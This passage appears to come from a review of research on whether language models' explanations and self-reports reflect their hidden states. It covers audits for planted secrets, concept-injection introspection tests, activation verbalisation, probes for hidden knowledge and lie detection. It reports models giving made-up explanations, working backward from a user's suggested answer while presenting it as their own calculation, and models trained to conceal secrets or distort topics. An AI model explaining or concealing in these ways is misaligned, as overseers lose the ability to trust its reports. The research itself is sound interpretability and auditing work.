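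The same problem affects the results for the user's gender. If a researcher begins a sentence about the user's gender, an ordinary model will probably finish it by naming one. Cywiński and colleagues could tell that the answers reflected training because they had trained both male and female versions, and the auditor nearly always identified the right one. An auditor with only one model could not tell whether the answer "female" was a secret or a guess. Similarly, ordinary Llama can decode some Base64, so it might reveal a hidden instruction that it had never learned to conceal.

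Ordinary models can look as if they hold a secret. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that once auditors knew which loyalty to look for and what triggered it, models with no such training also often produced outputs that looked loyal. Asking for a confession can also produce false positives. When Casademunt and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen3 model whether its last answer had contained inaccurate or biased statements, it confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

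False positives matter most when secrets are rare. Suppose an audit flags 90 percent of models that have a secret and 10 percent of models that don't. If half the models have secrets, as they might in a laboratory test, 90 percent of the flagged models have one. If only one model in 100 has a secret, that share falls to about 8 percent. An auditor could reduce the problem by running the same procedure on comparable models without the suspected training and by allowing "no secret" as an answer.

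## Whether a model's explanation reports what it did

After a model answers "95" to "What is 36 + 59?", the user can ask how it got the answer. The explanation may draw on the computation that produced 95, because the model can still access its hidden states from earlier in the conversation. Or the model may construct the explanation from only the text of the question and answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer, so an explanation that gives a correct way to add the numbers can still be unfaithful.

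### Adding 36 and 59

The researchers who swapped Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes. One estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model can get the right answer without carrying.

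When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9, which is the method taught in schools. They traced the answer "95" in this conversation too, and found the same two routes as before.

Claude's account was partly right. It did use the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, but the researchers found no carrying, so it probably made up the carried 1 when explaining its answer. Claude used the same last-digit step when it completed a journal citation with the year 1995. When the researchers replaced that step with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the year changed to 1998.

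They suggest that models learn to explain addition by imitating explanations in their training data, and learn to add by a separate process. If so, a model's explanation may not match the method it used. Their tracing method is incomplete and could have missed a carrying step, and the result covers only one sum in one model. It is good evidence that an explanation can differ from the computation, but it can't show how often that happens.

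### Explanations that leave out the cause

Models can also give reasons that omit what decided the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions and supported the choice with reasoning that didn't mention the pattern.

The 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found similar behavior in the model's internal computation. In one problem, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Claude can't compute that cosine directly. It worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to reach the new one. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which Claude can compute,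 it got the right result whatever the user suggested.

In both cases, the researchers found the omission by changing the prompt. This method works when the cause is in the visible text, but it can't establish whether a model is describing something represented only in its hidden states, such as an unstated doubt about an essay it has graded.

### Planting a state for the model to report

In concept injection, the method behind Claude's report of "lightning" in the workspace study, researchers put a known state into the model, so they don't have to reconstruct its internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this on nine released Claude models. To represent "bread", he recorded the hidden state just before a model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for other words. He then told the model that he could inject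 thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials he added the "bread" pattern at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply, and in control trials he added nothing.

A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. None of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials, so a false-alarm rate above about 3 percent is unlikely. The 20 percent may be slightly high, because Lindsey picked the layer and strength after seeing the results.

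This design can distinguish a report from a guess because the visible text is the same in both kinds of trial. A model that was guessing, or playing the part of a machine with thoughts, would claim to detect something equally often in both and would rarely name "bread".

The yes-or-no question also matters, because injecting "bread" pushes a model towards that word. A model asked what it is thinking about could therefore name bread without recognising anything about its own state, but the push gives it no obvious reason to say "yes" when asked whether it detects a thought. It might still say yes because that creates an opening to talk about bread, so Lindsey tried a prompt that let the model discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still reported a detection in 18 percent of 50 trials. The injections also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions to which it normally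 said no.

The model has to claim that it detects an injected concept before it mentions the concept, because otherwise it could have learned about the injection by reading its own output. After an injection of "amphitheaters", for example, the model denied detecting anything, used the word by accident, and only then changed its answer. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed", which shows that the concept was affecting its reply.

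Users who ask for an explanation don't normally warn the model that someone may have tampered with it. When Lindsey left out the warning and asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent. But only 2 of the 50 replies gave any sign that the model had recognised the concept.

### Whether a model consults its earlier state

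Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an ordinary request for an explanation. He showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word. Models usually said it was an accident.

When he injected "bread" while the model was processing the original sentence, Opus 4.1 became more likely to say the word was intentional. Injecting it only after the reply had no similar effect. He also injected unrelated words to check that disturbing the model wasn't enough by itself. The text of the conversation was the same throughout, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier hidden states.

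This is the best evidence here that a model can consult an earlier state when it explains an answer. But the explanation was false, since Lindsey had chosen the word himself, and the model made up a reason why bread had come to mind. A single reply can therefore combine a claim that depends on the model's earlier state with a story that doesn't, and someone who sees only the reply can't tell which is which.

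### Replications on open models

Two later studies repeated the injection test on open-weight models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two very large models, Qwen and Llama. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, focused on Gemma 3 27B. The table gives the highest rates across layers for Qwen and Llama, and the rates at a single setting for Gemma.

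| Model | Claimed detection | Claimed detection and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The studies chose their settings differently, so the table isn't a ranking. In the last row, the researchers removed a direction in Gemma's hidden states associated with refusing requests. They suspected that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts, and that this also suppressed true reports. The large increase supports this suspicion, although false alarms also rose.

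A model's denial that it detects an injected concept is therefore very weak evidence that none was injected. If researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, a denial from ordinary Gemma still leaves a 47 percent chance that the trial included an injection. With refusal suppressed, a denial leaves a 28 percent chance.

Training also seems to create the ability to distinguish trials with an injection from control trials. Before Gemma was trained to act as an assistant, it reported detecting a thought in 42 percent of control trials, about as often as in trials with an injection. In OLMo 3.1 32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training, false alarms disappeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

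### A general tendency to say yes

Control trials without an injection can't rule out a bias that the injection itself causes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports such a bias in small open models. The test measured how much an injection raised the margin of "Yes" over "No" when the models were asked whether they had detected an injected thought, and when they were asked a factual question whose correct answer was no. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the margin rose by almost exactly the same amount for both questions, because the injection made the models more likely to say yes to any question.

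Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias of this kind in their larger models, but the wording of the question mattered a lot. At many layers, Qwen answered yes as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better settings, it answered yes in 29 percent of coherent trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 percent when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the better settings, Qwen still reported its own injections more often than it gave any of these false answers, so some of the effect remains. The difference between those rates is a fairer measure of the effect than the raw detection rate.

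Asking a question that can't be answered "yes" or "no" avoids the problem. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), models had to say which of ten tokens had received the injection. All three models tested beat the 10 percent expected from guessing, even when the researchers shuffled the labels on the tokens. The models couldn't reliably locate the concept word when it replaced a token without an injection, so they weren't simply picking out a word that looked odd.

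### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75 percent of the time. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple". Lederman and Mahowald found that wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, and saw no sign that the guesses were related to the injected concept. They conclude that models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this view, a model correctly answers "bread" because the injection is still making that word more likely.

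To test this, the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Detection barely changed, but Qwen named the right concept much less often when the injection was at deeper layers. Correct names also tended to appear later in the reply than wrong ones, as if the injection took time to overcome the default answer, "apple". The researchers compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's influential 1977 account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up the details.

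The evidence is weaker at the earlier layers, where stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Those layers include the ones where its reports about itself were most clearly separate from its reports about another model. Lederman and Mahowald point out that an injection's effects can persist in the saved hidden states without the model recognising them. A simpler explanation, that the model sometimes does detect the content, is also possible. The wrong guesses can't settle which is right, because they come from trials in which the model failed to identify the concept.

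*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections accurately, but questions whether they represent their own state or only react to an irregularity and report it. A smoke alarm responds to smoke without representing anything about itself. One of Lindsey's criteria for introspection requires a model to represent its own state, and he acknowledges that he didn't demonstrate this directly.

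Researchers can also train models to report their internal states better. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that learned to name injected concepts that were not used in its training. This could be useful for monitoring models. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that training may create a new mechanism for the task, in which case success after training doesn't show that the original model could report its states.

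Injection is a crude disturbance that doesn't occur in normal use, and detecting it is much simpler than describing how two routes combined to produce 95. A model could pass every test of this kind and still explain the sum incorrectly, as the result of carrying the 1.

### Asking another model to describe the hidden state

If a model's own account is unreliable, a researcher can use a second model to describe the first one's hidden states, a method known as activation verbalisation. The researcher copies a hidden state from the first model while it processes a text, such as a sentence about the United States. The researcher then inserts that state into the second model while it processes a question, such as "What is the currency?", and the second model writes an answer. The two are often copies of the same model.

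*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines two methods that insert one model's hidden states into a second model, which describes them. Patchscopes inserts the hidden state from a single token and needs no extra training when the two models are copies of each other. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the states from every token at one layer and trains the second model to answer questions about them.

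Li and colleagues began with a test from earlier research, with questions about currencies, athletes, products and constellations. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT averaged 64 percent and Patchscopes 38 percent. They then gave an ordinary copy of Llama the original text and the question but no hidden states, and it also scored 64 percent. With Ministral 8B, the text-only version beat both methods. A high score on this test therefore doesn't require any information from inside the target model.

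Even when the describing model receives only hidden states, it could be recovering the input text from them and working from that. Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the target's input from its hidden states, then had ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. This method performed as well as LIT on average across the six question types. The result is consistent with the proof that different prompts almost always produce different hidden states.

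To find out whose knowledge the descriptions reflect, the researchers needed facts that only one of the models had learned. They invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained models on these people's biographies. The table shows average accuracy over six attributes.

| Which model had learned the invented facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 35% | 24% |
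| Describing model only | 37% | 27% |

Both methods did slightly better when the target had learned nothing (bottom row) than when both models had learned the facts. If the descriptions reflected what the target knew, the bottom row would be near zero. The scores in the lower two rows aren't impressive, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes was marked correct if any of its many outputs was right. But they are strong evidence that the describing model was supplying its own facts.

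The top row is harder to interpret because a describing model that was never trained on an invented country may be unable to name it, even if the hidden state contains it. Another test avoids most of this difficulty by using real attributes. Li and colleagues trained a target on biographies in which they had shuffled the attributes among people, so that a person's name no longer predicted their country or favourite food. The describing model's answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the ones the target had learned.

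These results cover two methods, small models and mostly questions with short factual answers, so they don't show that descriptions of hidden states are always uninformative. In AuditBench, tools that describe activations in words gave an investigator some help in finding behaviours that researchers had planted in the target model. A planted behaviour isn't stored in the describing model, so a correct description of it has to come from the target's hidden states or from a guess. By contrast, nearly every model has stored Obama's birthday, so the describing model could supply "August 4" itself, and that description would be almost worthless as evidence about the target.

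### Changing the state but not the text

Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs that the describing model and the target model answer differently, then checking whether the describing model's answer changes when it receives the target's hidden states. Researchers can test a model's account of itself in a similar way, by changing its hidden state while keeping the visible text the same and seeing whether the explanation changes to match. Lindsey's "bread" experiment did this for a model's claim about its intention.

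While a model computes 36 + 59, a researcher could replace the step that finds the last digit with the step for adding two numbers ending in 9, but still write "95" as the model's answer. The altered computation points to a number ending in 8. If the model's explanation reports what it did, it should mention the 8 or reject 95. If the explanation is the usual account of carrying the 1, the model probably constructed it from the numbers in the text.

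An intervention that tests a model's explanation should stop before the explanation begins, because otherwise it may push the model towards certain words. The usual checks on interventions also apply. The researcher has to confirm that the intervention affected the original computation, since otherwise even a faithful explanation would stay the same.

A researcher could run the same test on an essay grade. Suppose a model gives an essay 4 out of 5 and cites a weak conclusion as the reason. The researcher could change the model's internal representation of the conclusion's quality while it grades, keep the 4 in the transcript, and ask for the reason again. If the model still cites the conclusion, it may have identified that weakness only by rereading the essay after being asked.

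## Risks of crediting or denying unexpressed knowledge

Public accounts of findings about hidden states often describe models as if they were people keeping secrets. *LLMs: They Know More Than They Let On (And That's a Problem)*, an undated article from the United Nations University, summarises *Inside-Out*, the study in which a probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often than output probabilities did. The article correctly explains that models can recognise answers they fail to generate, but then claims that models know "a stunning 40% more" than they show and "actively hide their knowledge".

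The 40 percent is a relative gap between average ranking scores, not a count of extra facts. The article also claims that when researchers added the correct answer to the candidates, the model's internal scoring "often" ranked it highest. That happened for 9 percent of all questions, or about one in six of those for which the model had never generated a correct answer. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) notes that the public often attributes human-like qualities to language models, a habit that wording like the article's encourages.

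### Crediting a model with too much

One mistake is to credit a model with knowledge that the questioner supplied. For 64 percent of the questions in *Inside-Out*, the model never sampled the reference answer in its exact wording, so Gekhman and colleagues added it to the answers that the probe assessed. A user who asks "Wasn't it made by Volvo Buses?" and gets a "yes" has also supplied the answer.

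Another risk is mistaking stored information for something the model was considering when it answered. The phrase "let on" suggests that Gemma 2 9B was considering Volvo Buses when it answered that BMW made the Volvo B58 bus. The probe can't show this, because it read the hidden states after researchers had supplied "Volvo Buses". Gekhman and colleagues suspect nearly the opposite, that models struggle even to consider such answers as candidates. They compare this to a person having a word on the tip of the tongue.

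The most serious mistake is to treat a failure to state something as a decision to withhold it. To withhold an answer, a model would have to represent it at the time and use that representation to keep it out of the output. Researchers trained the Taboo models to do something like this with their secret words, but there is no comparable evidence for Gemma. When researchers asked Gemma whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, it gave "correct" a probability of 98 percent, which would be odd if it were hiding the answer. It gave "correct" the same probability when asked about the wrong answer "BMW Group", so confusion seems a more likely explanation than concealment.

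Gekhman and colleagues are partly responsible for the misreading, because they chose the term "hidden knowledge" and write that a model can know an answer "perfectly" without ever generating it. They define both ideas by how answers are ranked, but headlines are too short to include the definitions.

### Denying an ability after one failure

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe the opposite error, which they call "auxiliary oversight". This is the assumption that a model must lack an ability if it fails a test designed to measure it, even though the test may also have required something else.

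Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether models distinguish sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They asked models which sentence was better, and separately compared the probabilities that the models gave the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. A model can favour correct grammar in its own text and still fail a question about grammar, because the question also requires it to compare two numbered sentences and reply with a number.

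*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example from false-belief tests, which check whether someone understands that another person is mistaken. A model without chat training may be unable to answer in the required format but give the right continuation a higher probability.

Unequal test conditions can also make a model seem to lack knowledge it has. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

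A model can also fail for internal reasons. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition (the kind used to add hours on a clock) and found that a network could develop a general method but still get new sums wrong because memorised answers from its training interfered. Its accuracy on new sums improved only after further training removed the memorised answers.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a model's method just because people don't use it. For instance, Claude adds 36 and 59 by two routes, which isn't the method taught in school. They judge a method by whether it works for new numbers, which a table of memorised sums couldn't handle.

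### Competence, performance and excuses

Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is how it behaves on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction in 1965, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that anyone comparing people with machines needs it. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect unsupported objects to fall, and may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

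An enthusiast can excuse any failure as a performance problem, and then no result could count against an ability. Firestone's examples suggest removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak English, perhaps because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which made it much harder to blame his vocal tract.

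Firestone applies the same reasoning to a 2018 study of nine image-recognition networks, which performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Poor visual acuity, a restricted choice of answers or a task that favoured people couldn't explain the failure. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million examples.

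According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), an excuse for a model's failure should count only if it explains the failure better than a lack of ability does. Its example is the trouble models have had counting the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. We can check this excuse by putting spaces between the letters. If the model still miscounts, tokens weren't the only problem.

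Some explanations for a model's failure are harder to settle because people disagree about what the ability includes. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that models could match average human performance on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell (2024) shuffled the alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which models did poorly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Success with a counting tool would support that reply, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks that tracking positions is part of solving the puzzle.

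People find sentences harder as more clauses nest inside one another, and linguists usually blame limited memory. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) raises a more basic objection by arguing that language models have no such split between competence and performance. It sees no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how models handle these sentences. Lampinen's result weakens this objection a little, since a few examples did change how models handled nested sentences, but examples aren't extra memory. The objection looks wrong for reasoning problems, because models that fail a problem when they answer immediately often solve it after writing out steps.

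Even when there is a sound excuse for a model's first answer, competence doesn't establish that the model had the relevant distinction at the time. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and a model can have that capacity without having done the computation. They describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars "because the ____ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more. Millière and Rathkopf reasonably call this latent competence, but the model may have constructed the right answer only during the later repetitions.

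### What would count as knowing

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro and colleagues turn five philosophical definitions of knowledge into standards for language models. In each, p stands for a statement such as "Platypuses are mammals".

- **True belief:** p is true, and the model is confident of p and of everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it.
- **Predictive accuracy:** the same, except that only relevant consequences count and the model only has to get them right most of the time.
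- **Justified true belief:** p is true, the model is confident of it, and there is a justification, such as sound written reasoning or a training text that states p.
- **Intellectual virtue:** p is true, and the model believes it only because it is aiming at the truth, which excludes lucky guesses.
- **Knowledge as basic:** p is in the model's "knowledge bank". Fierro and colleagues advise against this one, because if the bank is just whatever the model outputs, knowing is no different from asserting.

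They tried some of these standards on Llama 3 8B. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, that mammals don't lay eggs, and that platypuses do. The last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so Llama fails the true-belief standard. It passes the predictive standard because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always right, and the justified one because it gave a sound step-by-step explanation when asked.

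Both the fail and the second pass are debatable. Many people who know about platypuses would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning it as a generalisation. A model can construct a good explanation after answering, so the explanation may be unrelated to the original "yes".

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Only 11 percent of the philosophers thought that language models know things now, compared with 34 percent of the computer scientists. When asked about models in theory, 24 percent of the philosophers and 55 percent of the computer scientists thought they could know things. The virtue definition was popular with both groups, although there is no agreed way to test it. Sixty percent of the philosophers disagreed with the predictive definition, which is closer to how researchers test models.

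Other philosophers look inside the model, because behaviour alone is a poor guide. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the point with a traveller who may find her way without a map or get lost with one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for treating an internal representation as a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on matters where we would expect the model to be right.
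- **Coherence:** it gives consistent verdicts on rewordings, negations and combinations of statements.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to decide what to output.

A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein think it possible that no representation in current models meets them well enough. They see some weak evidence against uniformity, because an earlier study found different directions for truth in positive and negative statements about cities.

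### One answer, several verdicts

Gemma's answers about the Volvo B58 show how far these standards differ. In 1,000 samples, it never generated "Volvo Buses" but sometimes generated "Volvo", which also counted as correct. To keep the case simple, suppose it had generated neither.

| Standard | Does Gemma know that Volvo Buses made the B58? |
|---|---|
| Reliable correct answers | No, because it never gives the answer |
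| Correct ranking by a probe | Yes, because the probe scores "Volvo Buses" above every wrong answer |
| Belief-like representation | Not established, because nobody has tested whether Gemma uses what the probe detects |
| True belief, strict or predictive | Only if the probe's score counts as confidence and Gemma also gets the consequences right, such as that the B58 is a bus |
| Justified true belief | Only if the probe's score counts as confidence and there is a sound justification |
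| Intellectual virtue | Only if the probe's score counts as confidence and the ranking doesn't merely reflect the word "Volvo" in the question |

The last three rows depend on where we measure confidence. Fierro and colleagues define belief as high confidence in a statement relative to the alternatives. Gemma was far more likely to generate "BMW" than "Volvo Buses", so if we measure confidence by its output probabilities, it believes the wrong answer. If we use the probe's scores instead, it believes the correct one.

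Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement seems the most informative to test next. A researcher could alter the representation that the probe detects and check whether this changes Gemma's judgement when it is asked if "Volvo Buses" is correct. If it did, the representation would guide verification even though it fails to guide generation, and a plain yes or no to "does it know?" would omit that difference.

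### Calling a false answer a lie

Lying usually means saying something one believes to be false in order to mislead. Researchers have sometimes claimed to detect lying when they had measured much less. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) relied on probes that separated true statements from false ones, using data that contained no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Those probes didn't reliably detect truth, let alone an intention to mislead. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, and some training on other negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

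Casademunt and colleagues describe lie detection as classifying whether a response is false, so even a perfect detector would flag Gemma's "BMW", which was probably a mistake rather than a lie. The word "dishonesty" better suits the censored models in their study, because developers trained those models to avoid or distort certain subjects. They chose such models partly because earlier researchers had tested their methods on models trained specifically to lie, and that kind of dishonesty may not resemble dishonesty that arises in other ways.

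Refusing to look for unstated reasons is also risky. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and bases its recommendations partly on race or gender but gives other, respectable reasons. An employer who accepted the stated reasons would miss the discrimination, whether or not the model was lying.

### Deciding whether information is gone

Developers who train a model to stop giving out private or dangerous information need to know whether the information is gone or the model has only stopped stating it. Repeated questioning can't settle this. Gekhman and colleagues point to earlier results suggesting that, after further training, a model can still encode information about a fact it no longer recalls. The smaller censored Qwen3 model is a clearer example. Honesty training on unrelated subjects nearly tripled the share of sensitive facts it revealed.

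A probe can also credit a model with knowledge it lacks. Suppose a developer removes someone's home address from a model, and a probe still ranks the true address above nine false ones. The probe may have detected only that the street is in the right city. The developer should run the same test on a comparable model that never saw the address. If the true address comes first there too, the original result provides little evidence about whether the removal worked.

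A successful ranking can still be a privacy risk even if the address has to be supplied. Someone with access to the model's internals and a list of every address in the city could score them all and keep the highest-scoring one. The practical privacy risk depends on how much effort it takes to recover the address, which a developer can measure without deciding whether the model "knows" it.

### Reporting what a model can do

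Results for the three smaller models in *Inside-Out* show how much a reported ability depends on the procedure used to measure it. A selector that always picked a correct answer when a model's 1,000 samples contained one would have been right 44.3 percent of the time on average.

Saying that these models "can" answer 44 percent of the questions would be seriously misleading, because reaching that figure requires a perfect selector, which has to know the answers already. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the correct samples may be guesses. With greedy decoding, a user would get correct answers to 21.2 percent of the questions, and a developer with a probe and a lot of computation could reach only 23.7 percent.

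Low scores need the same care. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) reports higher scores from models' internal states than from their answers to prompts, and finds that chat training improved the answers without significantly changing the internal scores. It calls the internal scores "competence", which is too generous without evidence that the models use the information, but the comparison shows that a poor score on prompted questions can understate what a model has learned. Evaluators can avoid much of this confusion by reporting the prompt, the number of examples and samples, and how much reasoning the model could write before answering.

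### When missed knowledge is dangerous

A safety evaluator might reply that some over-attribution is prudent. If a model may have stored instructions for making a weapon, wrongly assuming that it hasn't could be far worse than wrongly assuming that it has. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous knowledge, L the loss from missing it, and C the cost of an unnecessary precaution. If the precaution works, it is worth taking when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or

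p > C/(C + L).

If missing a model's hidden knowledge would do 99 times as much harm as restricting access needlessly, the evaluator should restrict access whenever the probability that the model has the knowledge is above 1 percent. Even a doubtful probe result could meet that threshold.

This is a good argument for precautions, but it doesn't make the model any more likely to have the knowledge. An evaluator can restrict a model and still report a 2 percent chance that it has stored the instructions. Tests can lower that probability, but if the evaluator treats every failure as possible concealment, no result can clear a model, and the developer has little reason to run the tests. Agreeing beforehand on which prompts, reasoning budgets and further training to try would leave some doubt, but it would let a thorough negative result count as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

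Assuming that a model knows more than it expresses isn't always the cautious choice. A hospital that made this assumption about a model's medical knowledge might rely on it too heavily, and a doctor can't use a correct diagnosis that the model never generates. But a weapon recipe that ordinary users never see could still be dangerous if one determined person can extract it.
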